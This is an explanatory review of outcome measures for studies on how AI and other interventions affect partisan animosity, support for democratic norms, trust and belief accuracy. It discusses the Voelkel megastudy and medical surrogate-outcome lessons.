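# Choosing outcome measures for studies of how AI affects democratic attitudes and collective reasoning

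## The outcomes researchers measure and how they measure them

An outcome measure is whatever researchers record to judge whether something had an effect. A drug trial might count heart attacks or track blood pressure. Studies of how AI affects politics have no outcome as obvious as these. The political scientists, psychologists and computer scientists who run them have borrowed most of their measures, usually survey questions, from older research on polarization, support for democracy and misinformation.

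Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot that discusses politics, or an algorithm that reorders social media posts, helps democracy have to pick a main outcome, ideally before collecting any data. They could ask participants how they feel about supporters of the other party, or whether their own side should accept losing an election. They could also check whether participants' beliefs are true, or see whether participants sign a petition.

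Researchers need to define and measure partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes separately to find out whether they change together. In the 2024 experiment *Megastudy testing 25 treatments to reduce antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity*, Voelkel, Stagnaro and Chu point out that scholars often assume people who come to dislike the other party less will also become less willing to break democratic rules. If that were right, one quick question about dislike could serve as a surrogate outcome, a measure that stands in for the one that matters.

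### Some vocabulary for experiments

A survey might show that heavy chatbot users dislike the other party more than most people do, but they may have felt that way before they started using chatbots. Random assignment addresses this problem by letting chance decide who gets the treatment. The groups then start out alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the treatment or from chance.

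What the control group does instead of receiving the treatment affects how a study's results can be interpreted. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the control group chatted with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic, so everyone in the experiment spent time talking to an AI. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested new ranking algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X. The control group's feeds went through the same server as the treated feeds, with the same half-second delay, but the posts stayed in their usual order. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) had no untreated group. Everyone talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican, and the baseline was a chatbot that shared the participant's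 party and agreed with them. An effect in that experiment is a difference between two political conversations, which is harder to interpret than a difference between a conversation and none.

Researchers report effects in a few standard units. If 20 per cent of the control group and 30 per cent of the treated group sign a petition, the effect is 10 percentage points, or a 50 per cent increase. A headline may use either figure, so it is worth checking which. Voelkel and colleagues put all their attitude questions on scales from 0 to 100 and also call a one-point shift on those scales a percentage point.

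Researchers usually compare outcomes on different scales by converting effects to standard deviations (SDs), which measure the typical spread of people's answers around the average. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, the gap between participants' warmth towards their own party and towards the other party had an SD of about 30 points before their conversations. A treatment that narrowed this gap by 3 points would have an effect of 0.1 SD. In a sample with an SD of 20 points, the same 3-point change would be an effect of 0.15 SD.

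Preregistration means filing a dated plan, before seeing the data, that names the main outcomes and the analysis. Without such a plan, a team could measure many outcomes and write its paper about one that came out statistically significant by luck. By convention, researchers call a result significant if luck alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 per cent of the time. If a treatment does nothing and a team measures ten unrelated outcomes, the chance that at least one comes out significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent.

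Stray and colleagues filed their analysis plan, with ten main outcomes, in August 2024, before they altered anyone's feed. They mistakenly defined social trust as the average of a general trust question and a question about having friends in the other party, which belonged to their polarization measure. They also didn't specify exactly how they would combine the polarization questions. They disclosed both problems and published the trust results with and without the friendship question, so readers can check whether the error matters. Their experience is a good reason to write down the formula for each outcome as well as its name.

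### Feelings towards the other party

Partisan animosity is dislike of people who support the opposing party. The standard measure is the feeling thermometer, a rating from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). In a typical version, Kim and colleagues asked "How would you rate your feelings toward Republicans?", with a slider from "extremely cold or unfavorable" to "extremely warm or favorable", and then asked the same question about Democrats. In the older spoken version, which Good Authority's *Americans' views of the opposite party have declined even further* reproduces, interviewers explain that ratings above 50 degrees are favourable, ratings below 50 are unfavourable, and 50 is for people with no particular feeling either way.

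Affective polarization is warmth towards one's own party minus warmth towards the other, while partisan animosity depends only on the rating of the other party. People often use the two terms interchangeably, which causes confusion.

A hypothetical voter rates her own party at 85 and the other party at 25, a gap of 60. After talking to a chatbot, she rates her own party at 80 and the other party still at 25, so the gap narrows to 55. The researchers could truthfully report that her affective polarization fell by five points, even though her partisan animosity, or dislike of the other party, hasn't changed. The table gives other hypothetical cases that the gap alone can't tell apart.

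| What happens | Warmth towards own party | Warmth towards other party | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 85 | 25 | 60 |
| She cools on her own party | 80 | 25 | 55 |
| She warms to the other party | 85 | 30 | 55 |
| She cools on both equally | 75 | 15 | 60 |
| A different voter, who dislikes both parties | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The fourth row is probably the most worrying, because the respondent now likes the other party much less but her score hasn't changed. Researchers can easily fix this by publishing the two ratings separately, since they already need both to calculate the gap.

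Teams also calculate polarization scores differently, so three papers could each report "less polarization" based on a different calculation. Kim and colleagues used only the thermometer gap. Stray and colleagues averaged it with the gap in how comfortable people are having friends from each party. Voelkel and colleagues measured animosity without an own-party rating, averaging the thermometer rating with the result of a small game involving real money.

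Partisan animosity became the usual outcome partly because researchers have measured it for decades. The American National Election Studies (ANES), an academic survey of American voters, has party thermometer ratings from 1978 to 2024. Tyler and Iyengar (2023), in *Testing the Robustness of the ANES Feeling Thermometer Indicators of Affective Polarization*, note that some scholars call the thermometer the "workhorse" measure of the field. Researchers can use these ratings to compare a treatment's effect with the trend over time. Voelkel and colleagues, for instance, put the long-run rise in animosity at about 0.6 points a year, so a treatment that lowered it by 3 points would undo roughly five years of the rise, at least on the day of the survey.

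The question is also short, and answers to it shift readily after brief treatments, which makes it attractive to a team with ten minutes of a participant's time. When Voelkel and colleagues invited academics and practitioners to submit treatments, animosity was the target that submitters named most often. But these reasons for choosing animosity don't show that it is the outcome that matters most to a democracy.

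### Support for breaking democratic rules

Antidemocratic attitudes come in three kinds, and Voelkel and colleagues measured each one with its own questions.

Support for undemocratic practices means approving of actions by one's own party that violate fair elections, checks and balances or civil liberties. For example, researchers ask Republicans and Democrats how much they agree that their own party "should not accept the results of elections if they lose". Support for partisan violence means approving of violence by one's own side against the other. Researchers ask people how justified violence would be if the opposing party won more races in the next election. To measure support for undemocratic candidates, they ask people how they would vote if they learned that their own party's candidate had told the party not to accept defeat.

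Questions about practices are kept separate from questions about candidates because people can answer them differently. A voter can think it wrong to reject an election result and still vote for a politician who does so, because the alternative is to vote for the other party. Only the candidate question makes respondents choose between a principle and their party.

Wording also matters within each kind. Stray and colleagues built their violence measure from two questions, one about violence in pursuit of political goals and one about whether it is ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders. Threats are much milder, so someone could accept them but reject violence. The researchers also asked people to guess how an average supporter of the other party would answer such questions. These guesses are beliefs about other people and don't directly measure whether the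 respondent supports violence.

### Trust in people, institutions, news and AI

Social trust is the belief that most people can be trusted. Stray and colleagues measured it with an item from the General Social Survey, a large American survey that isn't mainly about politics. Respondents place themselves between two statements, "most people can be trusted" and "you can't be too careful". On their scale, 0 was the trusting end and 100 the wary end, so a higher raw number means less trust, which is easy to misread in a table.

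Trust in institutions is separate from support for democracy, and a person can have one without the other. The American National Election Studies (ANES) has tracked trust in the federal government since 1958, with four answer options until 2012 and five since then. To measure trust in news, researchers typically ask people whether they agree that they can trust most news most of the time.

Trust in AI is the newest and least standardised of the four outcomes. Kim and colleagues asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether they trust systems like ChatGPT to give a "fair and accurate representation" of what a person thinks. The question covers only summarising, so someone could answer yes and still not trust a chatbot's account of a tax bill.

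Most people would agree that less animosity and less support for violence are better, but neither more nor less trust is always better. More trust in a news source is an improvement if the source is reliable and a problem if it isn't, so a study that measures only trust can't show whether the change was good.

### Whether people believe true things

Belief accuracy is how closely a person's beliefs match the established facts. Voelkel and colleagues had people rate statements that are true but awkward for their own side, such as that Joe Biden lawfully won the 2020 presidential election or that Donald Trump lawfully won in 2016. For their news quiz, Stray and colleagues took five recent political headlines, rewrote two to be false, and had participants mark each one true, false or unsure.

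A measure of accuracy needs a settled answer to score against, and many political disagreements, such as whether taxes are too high, have none. Beliefs about other people's views are a subtler case. Kim and colleagues asked participants to estimate how strongly Democrats and Republicans would agree with a given statement, which shows how far apart participants think the parties are. Measuring the accuracy of those estimates would also require surveying Democrats and Republicans on the same statement.

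Discernment is how much more a person believes (or shares) true claims than false ones. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) gives a common item, in which people see a headline and answer "how accurate is the claim in the above headline?" on a scale from 1 (not at all accurate) to 4 (very accurate). The researcher then subtracts the average rating of the false headlines from the average rating of the true ones.

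Researchers subtract belief in false claims from belief in true claims because a lesson can easily make people doubt both. Researchers who measured only belief in false claims would count such a lesson as a success, even if belief in true claims fell just as much. For this reason, *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference as its preregistered main outcome.

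Results also depend heavily on which headlines people see. Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*, warn that researchers' biases can easily affect which headlines they choose, and advise testing the headlines on other people first. They also describe the other common version of the task, in which participants say whether they would share a headline on social media, though this is still a survey answer and not a record of actual sharing.

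### What people do

A behavioural measure records an action. The attraction is that actions cost something, if only a minute of effort, and so people are less likely to perform them just to please the researchers. (Researchers call that kind of pleasing a demand effect.)

Hackenburg and colleagues measured whether people signed any of eight real British petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. After the conversation, participants said whether they wanted to sign. Those who did could go to a separate website, enter their first name, last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. The researchers counted only the people who completed all these steps. By comparison, the attitude question, a seven-point rating of support for the petition, took one click. In one of their two experiments, the researchers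 also recorded how much of a bonus payment people gave to the organisation, and how many times, up to 100, they clicked on a screen to raise more money for it.

Researchers can use behaviour to measure feelings as well as activism. Voelkel and colleagues gave each participant 50 cents to divide with a stranger who supported the other party, and treated smaller gifts as a sign of greater animosity. Some behavioural measures are precise, but researchers can learn little about politics from them. For example, Stray and colleagues' browser extension recorded every minute whether a participant had one of the three platforms open.

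### The quality of a discussion

Some studies need to measure a conversation or a group, which no single person's opinion captures. Kim and colleagues scored discussions with an index of seven features of participants' messages: gratitude, hedging, questions, toxicity, responsiveness to the chatbot, elaboration, and how positive or negative the wording was. They averaged each feature over a person's messages, converted the averages to SD units and summed them. They excluded the chatbot's messages because they had instructed it to be civil.

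Adding up the features gives each the same weight, so saying thank you counts as much as developing an argument. Researchers who care mainly about reasoning would want a different index. Participants also rated their satisfaction with the discussion on a five-point scale. Satisfaction is worth keeping separate from quality because a careful conversation can also be unpleasant.

Some outcomes of group deliberation describe the group as a whole, such as whether members reach agreement, how evenly they share the talking, or whether their joint answer to a factual question is better than the answers they gave alone. These measures require many participants. Two hundred people in groups of ten produce 200 thermometer ratings but only 20 group scores, so an effect has to be much larger to be distinguishable from chance.

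## Short survey experiments on reducing partisan animosity

In a short survey experiment, volunteers from online panels spend a few minutes on a treatment, such as watching a video or writing a paragraph, and then answer questions. The low cost lets researchers test thousands of people and ask each about animosity, democratic rules and violence in one sitting. If lowering animosity also makes people more committed to democracy, these experiments should detect the effect.

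Many scholars expected that reducing partisan animosity would also strengthen support for democratic norms. Kingzette, Druckman and colleagues (2021) argued in *How Affective Polarization Undermines Support for Democratic Norms* that hostility between the parties erodes support for principles such as checks and balances. On this view, most people endorse democratic rules in general but are reluctant to extend them to opponents they hate. Surveys often find that people who are more hostile to the other party also support democratic norms less. But something else, such as years of listening to angry politicians, could cause both, in which case a treatment that reduced the animosity would not change people's views on democracy.

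### Warmer feelings, unchanged views on democracy

Voelkel, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Interventions reducing affective polarization do not necessarily improve anti-democratic attitudes*, took three treatments that had reduced animosity in earlier research and tested what else they changed. In the first, participants thought of a supporter of the other party whom they liked and respected, and wrote about why. In the second, they guessed how the other party's supporters felt about a policy and then saw the real answers. In the third, they watched a video about the friendship between Joe Biden, a Democrat, and John McCain, a Republican, while that treatment's control group watched one about the history of neckties.

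The researchers ran three studies on 8,385 Americans in total. Every treatment reduced animosity by 2 to 4 points on the thermometer, and participants mostly also treated supporters of the other party better in games with real money. But no treatment reduced support for undemocratic candidates, for redrawing electoral districts to weaken the other party's votes, or for violence against its supporters. Two of the studies shuffled the order of the questions, so asking about democracy last can't explain the results there.

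Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there isn't one, so Voelkel and colleagues ran a Bayesian analysis to compare how well the data fit "no effect" and "some effect". The data mostly fit "no effect" better, and the exceptions were effects in the wrong direction.

Still, these treatments were weak, so a small spillover could have gone undetected. Suppose that each one-point drop in animosity reduced support for undemocratic practices by a quarter of a point. A treatment that lowered animosity by 3 points would then lower that support by 0.75 points. With 1,000 people in each group and an SD of about 23 points (the SD in Voelkel and colleagues' 2024 megastudy), the margin of error would be about 2 points either way, which is too wide to reliably detect the spillover.

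Broockman, Kalla and Westwood (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?*, used much stronger treatments to change people's feelings. Four of their five surveys used a trust game. Normally, one player receives some money and sends any share of it to a second player. The researchers triple that share, and the second player decides how much to send back. Here every participant played second, and the researchers controlled the behaviour of the first player, who was presented as a supporter of the other party. Over three rounds, some participants received a large share of the money and others received nothing. The fifth survey instead combined older treatments, including correcting misperceptions and asking participants to think about a friend in the other party.

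Broockman and colleagues shifted affective polarization among 12,341 participants by the equivalent of about three decades of change. The 2- to 4-point drop in the 2022 studies reversed only about three to seven years of the long-run rise in animosity.

Participants who had a good experience in the game felt more comfortable about dealing with the other party's supporters, but little else changed. Broockman and colleagues found no effect on support for democratic norms, which they measured partly with specific scenarios in which breaking a rule would help the participant's own party. Participants' estimates of unemployment and COVID-19 deaths didn't change either. When participants were told how their own member of Congress had voted on three issues, warmer feelings towards the other party didn't affect how they responded to those votes.

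Broockman and colleagues' explanation is that people making a political choice can consider more than how much they like the other party, such as the economy, the candidate's positions or how they have always voted. A vague survey question leaves out this context, so people answer based on their feelings about the party. Researchers who rely on vague questions will therefore overstate how much animosity matters, and Broockman and colleagues recommend questions that include context and trade-offs.

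The researchers in these experiments mostly managed to lower hostility, not raise it, so they could have missed damage that appears only as hostility climbs. They also measured everything right away, and views on democracy might change more slowly than hostility.

### Twenty-five treatments and eight outcomes

Researchers who test only a few treatments can't tell whether partisan animosity and antidemocratic attitudes generally change independently of each other or do so only under those treatments. A megastudy addresses this by testing many treatments at once with the same questions and control group. For their megastudy, Voelkel and colleagues received 252 ideas for treatments from 419 people in 17 countries and chose 25 with help from a panel of 29 experts. They then recruited 32,059 Democrats and Republicans, with 5,601 in the control group and an average of about a thousand in each treatment.

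The table covers all eight outcomes, each scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores being worse. Social distance means reluctance to have close contact with the other party's supporters, for instance as friends. The last column gives the effect-size correlation, which measures how closely the 25 treatments' effects on an outcome track their effects on animosity.

| Outcome | Control group average | Treatments that significantly reduced it | Effect-size correlation with animosity |
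|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan animosity | 68.1 | 23 | – |
| Support for undemocratic practices | 26.5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Support for partisan violence | 10.8 | 5 | −0.02 |
| Support for undemocratic candidates | 52.5 | 6 | 0.56 |
| Opposition to cooperation between the parties | 20.9 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Social distrust | 53.5 | 11 | 0.73 |
| Social distance | 30.7 | 12 | 0.71 |
| Biased evaluation of political facts | 51.6 | 5 | 0.45 |

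It matters which antidemocratic attitude researchers measure, because the averages differ. Most people rejected undemocratic practices, but the same people were about twice as favourable to undemocratic candidates from their own party.

The 25 treatments reduced partisan animosity by 5 points on average, and the most effective one reduced it by 10.5. The largest reduction in support for undemocratic practices was 5.8 points, and the largest reduction in support for violence was 2.8. If none of the treatments worked, about one would still appear to succeed on each outcome by chance, so five or six successes on an outcome are probably not all flukes. Support for violence started near zero, which left it little room to fall, and there are doubts about whether the survey questions measure it well.

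Researchers have spent far longer working out how to reduce animosity, and submitters also targeted it most often, so the counts of 23, 6 and 5 shouldn't be read as a ranking of how hard these attitudes are to change.

The treatments that reduced partisan animosity the most either showed likable people from the other side or reminded participants of an identity that both sides share. The most effective was a beer commercial. As *Political polarization threatens fairness and reciprocity in the USA* describes it, six people state their opinions on subjects such as feminism and climate change, then work in pairs to assemble furniture, which turns out to be a bar. Each pair sees videos of the other person's views only after finishing this work. They can then leave or stay and discuss their views over a beer, and all of them stay.

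Different treatments were best at reducing support for undemocratic practices. The most effective asked people how far the other party's supporters would go in backing undemocratic actions, then gave them survey results showing that the true level was quite low. An advertisement in which both candidates for governor of Utah promised to respect the election result also reduced support for undemocratic practices, as well as support for violence. Roughly speaking, people liked their opponents more after seeing that they were nice, and were less willing to excuse stealing an election after seeing that their opponents wouldn't do it.

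These corrections don't always work. *Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) notes that some researchers found no effect on support for undemocratic practices, and that others found that corrections reduced animosity but didn't change support for violence or undemocratic practices.

### Treatments that helped one outcome and hurt another

In the megastudy, treatments significantly worsened an antidemocratic attitude in five cases. Four of these were increases in support for undemocratic practices, and three of the four treatments that caused them also reduced partisan animosity.

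In one treatment, participants read that news media stir up polarization to win audiences, and that most Democrats and Republicans belong to an "exhausted majority" that is sick of it. This reduced partisan animosity by 10.2 points, the second-largest reduction among the treatments tested. It also made people less willing to vote for undemocratic candidates, but it raised their support for undemocratic practices. The treatment could therefore have looked highly effective or harmful, depending on which outcome a study measured.

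Writing about a likable supporter of the other party also raised support for undemocratic practices in the megastudy, although it lowered animosity. Essentially the same exercise lowered animosity in the 2022 studies without changing antidemocratic attitudes. Nobody has a good explanation. Voelkel and colleagues found that the groups who responded badly differed by treatment, conservative Republicans for some and conservative Democrats for others, so there is probably no single cause.

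In the fifth case, participants watched a video of unrest and police repression in countries where democracy had broken down to some degree, such as Venezuela and Turkey, ending with scenes from the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Support for undemocratic practices fell by 4.7 points, the second-best result on that outcome. But support for violence rose by 2.3 points, about a fifth of the control group's average. That increase was larger than four of the five significant reductions that other treatments achieved. The most conservative Republicans accounted for the rise. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that the Capitol footage caused it, since many Republicans regard that day as a legitimate protest.

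If the researchers had combined support for undemocratic practices and support for violence into a single "antidemocratic attitudes" score, the fall in one would have partly cancelled the rise in the other, and the video would have looked mildly helpful.

### Which effects travelled together

Each correlation in the table measures how closely the 25 treatments' effects on animosity track their effects on another outcome, such as social distrust. A correlation close to 1 means that treatments that reduce animosity more also tend to reduce distrust more. If the correlation is close to 0, a treatment's effect on animosity does little to predict its effect on distrust.

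Treatments that reduced partisan animosity more also tended to reduce social distrust more, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two effects. Effects on partisan animosity were only weakly correlated with effects on support for undemocratic practices (0.25) and were uncorrelated with effects on support for violence (−0.02). Effects on these last two outcomes, the attitudes that most obviously threaten democracy, were also only weakly correlated with each other (0.27). Each correlation is based on just 25 treatments, so the margins of error are wide.

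The specialists who design depolarization programmes expected the treatments to benefit democracy, but most of the expected benefits didn't occur. Voelkel and colleagues asked 98 academics and 51 practitioners who work on polarization to forecast the treatments' effects. The academics' forecasts implied a correlation of 0.46 between effects on animosity and effects on undemocratic practices, and the same for violence. The practitioners' forecasts implied about 0.5 for both.

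Support for undemocratic candidates is the exception, at 0.56. Voelkel and colleagues suggest that dislike of the other party matters here because turning against an undemocratic candidate can help that party win.

Among the treatments that worked mainly on animosity, only the four strongest, which each reduced it by at least 9 points, significantly reduced support for undemocratic candidates. That could explain why weaker treatments in earlier experiments had no such effect. The largest reductions in support for these candidates came from correcting beliefs about the other side's respect for democracy and from the video about democratic collapse.

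Two of the four interventions also included messages about democracy. One told participants that being American entails supporting democracy and rejecting violence, and another included a cartoon about how democracy lets people with different views work together. Either message could have reduced support for undemocratic candidates directly, rather than through warmer feelings. The beer commercial and the exhausted-majority text are better evidence that warmth itself can reduce that support, because neither relies on a lesson about democracy.

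### How long the effects last

Voelkel and colleagues surveyed 8,644 participants again about two weeks later to follow up ten treatments, including the seven that had reduced animosity most. Six of the ten still reduced it significantly. The treatments that had worked initially kept 32 per cent of their effect on animosity, 42 per cent on support for undemocratic candidates, 53 per cent on support for violence and 7 per cent on support for undemocratic practices.

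The original effects on violence were small, and half of a 2-point reduction is only 1 point. For undemocratic practices, 7 per cent of even the best result would be 0.4 points. Of the ten initial effects on these two outcomes that the researchers retested, only one was still significant.

Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood (2025), in *Why Depolarization is Hard*, pooled 77 treatments from 25 published studies and got similar numbers. The average treatment improved feelings towards the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, and the effect faded within two weeks. Dartmouth, Westwood's university, reports in *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025) that three quarters of the improvement had gone after one week. The effect faded faster than in the megastudy, probably because the megastudy's researchers mostly followed up their most effective treatments.

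Holliday and colleagues ran two new experiments to test whether people need a larger dose than a five-minute video. In one, with 3,500 people, they gave some participants several treatments in one sitting. In the other, with more than 5,000, they repeated a treatment over time. Neither approach produced significantly larger or longer-lasting effects.

*Experiments Can't Reduce Partisan Animosity* (Keskintürk, 2025) proposes that this happens because a brief treatment changes which considerations are at the front of someone's mind when they answer, but not their underlying disposition. A person who has just watched strangers bond over a beer thinks of those strangers when rating the other party, but a week later they think of whoever they usually think of. The stacking result fits this account, since several treatments that each taught people something new should have a larger combined effect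 than one alone.

This makes the treatments less promising as public messaging, but the experiments are still useful. Voelkel and colleagues say they wanted to learn which strategies work on which attitudes, not to find one-off treatments with lasting effects. For that purpose, an effect only has to last until the end of the survey. The results are a weaker guide to what a lasting fall in animosity would do, because all the correlations in the table describe attitudes on the day of the treatment. Views on democracy might change after months of warmer feelings toward the other party, but they may never do so.

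*Third Time's the Charm?*, a paper for a conference in April 2026, addresses this gap with three treatments that run over several weeks and support for democratic norms as the outcome. Longer contact between people is another candidate. The Dartmouth account describes genuine dialogue as the most effective way to reduce polarization, though hard to provide on a large scale. *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) argues that the benefit depends on what the two people talk about.

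### Tests outside the United States

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the US, which is unusual among democracies in having two dominant parties and very high partisan animosity. The political scientist Lars Erik Berntzen and five colleagues ran one experiment in nine democracies, with about 2,000 people in each. The University of Bergen's *Is political polarization dangerous?* presents the results as a challenge to the American findings.

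Most of the nine countries have several sizeable parties, so participants named the party whose supporters they liked least and answered questions about those supporters. One group read that research shows the two sides have a lot in common, and then wrote down at least three similarities. Another group did the same with differences, and a control group did neither.

Writing about similarities made people warmer towards their political opponents by about 10 points in the UK, 7 in Poland, and 3 to 5 in Germany, Sweden and Italy. The US gain of about 3 points fell just short of statistical significance, and there was little change in France, Spain or Brazil. Surprisingly, writing about differences didn't make people more hostile. The researchers had planned to compare the two writing tasks, but had to compare the similarities group with the control group instead.

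Across all nine countries combined, people who wrote about similarities became less inclined to avoid their opponents and less willing to discriminate against them. They also became more supportive of everyone's right to vote and of the disliked party's right to stand in elections, a result the American experiments hadn't produced. Support for aggression and tolerance of politicians who break the rules didn't change, so here too some outcomes shifted and others didn't, though the split was different.

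Berntzen concludes that "too much polarization is dangerous", but the country-by-country results support a weaker claim. In Italy, people warmed to their opponents but became more hostile to compromise and less democratic. In Brazil, support for undemocratic norms fell slightly even though feelings hadn't changed. In France, people became a little less inclined to avoid their opponents, though they liked them no better than before. If warmer feelings were the cause, these changes shouldn't have happened. Perhaps thinking hard about similarities affects views on democratic rights directly. The researchers' statistical analysis attributes the effects mainly to warmer feelings towards ordinary supporters rather than politicians, but it can't fully rule out other routes.

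Berntzen suggests that the American result may reflect polarization that is now too high for an experiment to reduce. That is hard to reconcile with the megastudy, in which 23 of 25 treatments succeeded. A simpler explanation is that this exercise barely changed Americans' feelings about the other party, so it can't show what changing those feelings would do. Americans' views on democracy might be harder to change than their feelings, after years in which both parties have accused each other of destroying democracy.

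*Dynamics of sociopolitical polarization and effects of misperception-correcting information*, by a separate team, shows how fragile such effects can be. The study tested corrections of misperceptions around Brazil's 2022 elections. Correcting beliefs about the other side's views on racial quotas reduced polarization on only one measure, participants' ratings of the other side's intelligence, and even there the Bayesian analysis slightly favoured no effect.

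### How much weight animosity deserves

One lesson researchers draw from these results is that partisan animosity is linked to many other attitudes. In the megastudy, treatments that reduced animosity also tended to increase trust in other people, willingness to mix with political opponents, support for cooperation between the parties, and acceptance of inconvenient facts. Someone who could measure only one outcome, and cared about how Americans get on with each other, would learn a lot from measuring animosity.

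Druckman, Green and Iyengar (2023), in *Does Affective Polarization Contribute to Democratic Backsliding in America?*, find little evidence that partisan animosity directly contributes to the decay of democratic institutions. They still think it is worth reducing because it makes governing harder.

The competing lesson is that partisan animosity is a separate problem from the democratic decay people fear. Broockman and colleagues hold this view most firmly. Druckman and his co-authors also give it some support, because they think democratic decay typically depends on what leaders do. Their paper opens with Al Gore, who accepted defeat in 2000 after a dispute over 537 votes in Florida, and Donald Trump, who refused to accept a much clearer defeat in 2020. Ordinary Americans came to dislike each other's parties far more in the years between, but Trump could have conceded despite that animosity.

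Both camps accept that the treatments change how people feel about dealing with opponents and that support for violence changes independently. They disagree about the outcomes in between, such as cooperation between the parties. Participants in the megastudy rated how much they would like to see Democrats and Republicans in office work together, and their answers moved with animosity, at 0.60. Broockman and colleagues told participants how a member of Congress had actually voted, including some bipartisan votes, and found no effect on whether they approved of that politician. The treatments changed a general wish but not a concrete judgement, as Broockman and colleagues' argument predicts. Someone who thinks general wishes eventually shape politics can still accept the hub view.

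In the US, there appears to be strong evidence for treating partisan animosity as separate from support for undemocratic practices and violence. It comes from several teams, dozens of treatments and more than 50,000 participants. Whether the same is true in other countries is an open question.

A more basic objection is that lower animosity isn't always an improvement. Keskintürk points out that people disagree about politics because they want different kinds of society, which is how democracy is supposed to work. *Partisan Animosity as Blame* proposes that dislike of the other party is largely a form of blame, and that treatments reduce it by acting on whatever makes people blame others. But blame is sometimes deserved. If a party tries to overturn an election, a voter who comes to like its supporters less may be reacting sensibly, and a treatment that reverses her reaction hasn't obviously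 helped. In Germany and Sweden, many people named supporters of the radical right as the group they liked least, and Berntzen's team suggests they may see limits on that party's rights as a defence of democracy.

Some partisan animosity clearly rests on factual mistakes. Druckman and his co-authors cite a survey in which people guessed that 32 per cent of Democrats were lesbian, gay or bisexual, when the true figure in the sample was about 6 per cent. Dislike based on an error that large is worth correcting, whatever one thinks about other partisan dislike. A feeling thermometer can't separate the two, because a voter who has learned something true about her opponents and a voter who has just watched a charming advertisement can give the same rating.

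## When one outcome can stand in for another

A team that measures partisan animosity in the hope of learning about democracy is using a surrogate outcome, even if it doesn't use that term. Trials that wait for patients to die are slow and expensive, so medical researchers have far more experience with surrogates, some of it bad.

### Heartbeats and deaths

Some people develop extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors once saw these as a warning of sudden death. Certain drugs suppress the extra beats, so prescribing them seemed sensible. Hundreds of thousands of patients a year were taking them, according to *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?* (DeMets, Psaty and Fleming, 2020).

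Then the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether two of the drugs saved lives. It enrolled 1,498 heart attack survivors, all of them patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the drugs were bound to improve the surrogate outcome. The researchers stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of ten months. By then 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

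*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a review of one of these drugs, argues that doctors then overreacted by applying the result to heart patients quite unlike those in the trial. A surrogate that fails in one setting may still work in another.

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict criterion for surrogates: a test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. In practice, if you already have a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment they received should not improve your prediction of their risk. The surrogate used for the heart drugs fails this criterion badly. In a political study, two people who finish with the same animosity score should be equally likely to support undemocratic practices, even if only one of them saw the treatment video.

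Comparing treated and untreated people with the same score can mislead. Suppose a video lowers everyone's animosity by 10 points. A treated person who scores 60 would have scored 70 without the video, so he is naturally more hostile than an untreated person who scores 60. If naturally hostile people are also more in favor of breaking rules, the treated person will look worse on that measure, even though the video didn't change his views on rules. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* describes the general problem, which is that Prentice's approach ignores common causes of the surrogate and the final outcome, so it isn't equivalent to an experiment that controls the surrogate directly.

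### Why a surrogate can work for one treatment and fail for another

The underlying logic fits on one line:

effect on the final outcome = (effect on the surrogate × causal effect of the surrogate on the final outcome) + effect by other routes

*Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of this formula at Netflix, where researchers care about long-term outcomes such as whether subscribers stay, but often have only short-term measures of engagement.

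Suppose each one-point fall in partisan animosity lowers support for undemocratic practices by 0.2 points. The table gives three invented treatments that each lower animosity by 5 points.

| Invented treatment | Effect through animosity | Effect by other routes | Total effect on support for undemocratic practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly video that never mentions democracy | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Correction of false beliefs about how opponents view elections | −1 | −4 | −5 |
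| Text that blames the media for division | −1 | +3 | +2 |

A researcher who measured only animosity would score all three the same. The correction is loosely modelled on a real treatment in the megastudy that lowered support for undemocratic practices, and the media text on one that raised it.

The formula also shows why validating a surrogate for one treatment doesn't validate it for all treatments. The "other routes" depend on the treatment, so a new type of treatment can bring new ones. DeMets and colleagues accept blood pressure as a valid surrogate in trials of drugs that lower it, but warn that a surrogate's validity may not carry over to another class of drugs, or even to another drug in the same class.

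This is a problem for research on AI because only one of the megastudy's 25 treatments was a chatbot. Voelkel and colleagues found that this chatbot, which quizzed participants on where the parties stand and corrected their mistakes, lowered animosity by 3.3 points. Even if animosity had been a perfect surrogate for all 25 treatments, that would be weak evidence that it is a good surrogate in studies of a chatbot that argues for a policy or an algorithm that reorders someone's feed for months.

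### Correlations across people and correlations across treatments

DeMets and colleagues warn that "a correlate does not a surrogate make". Cancer patients whose tumours shrink tend to live longer than patients whose tumours don't, but this doesn't show that a drug that shrinks more tumours will extend more lives. Patients who respond to treatment may have been healthier to begin with, and a drug can have long-term effects that an early scan misses.

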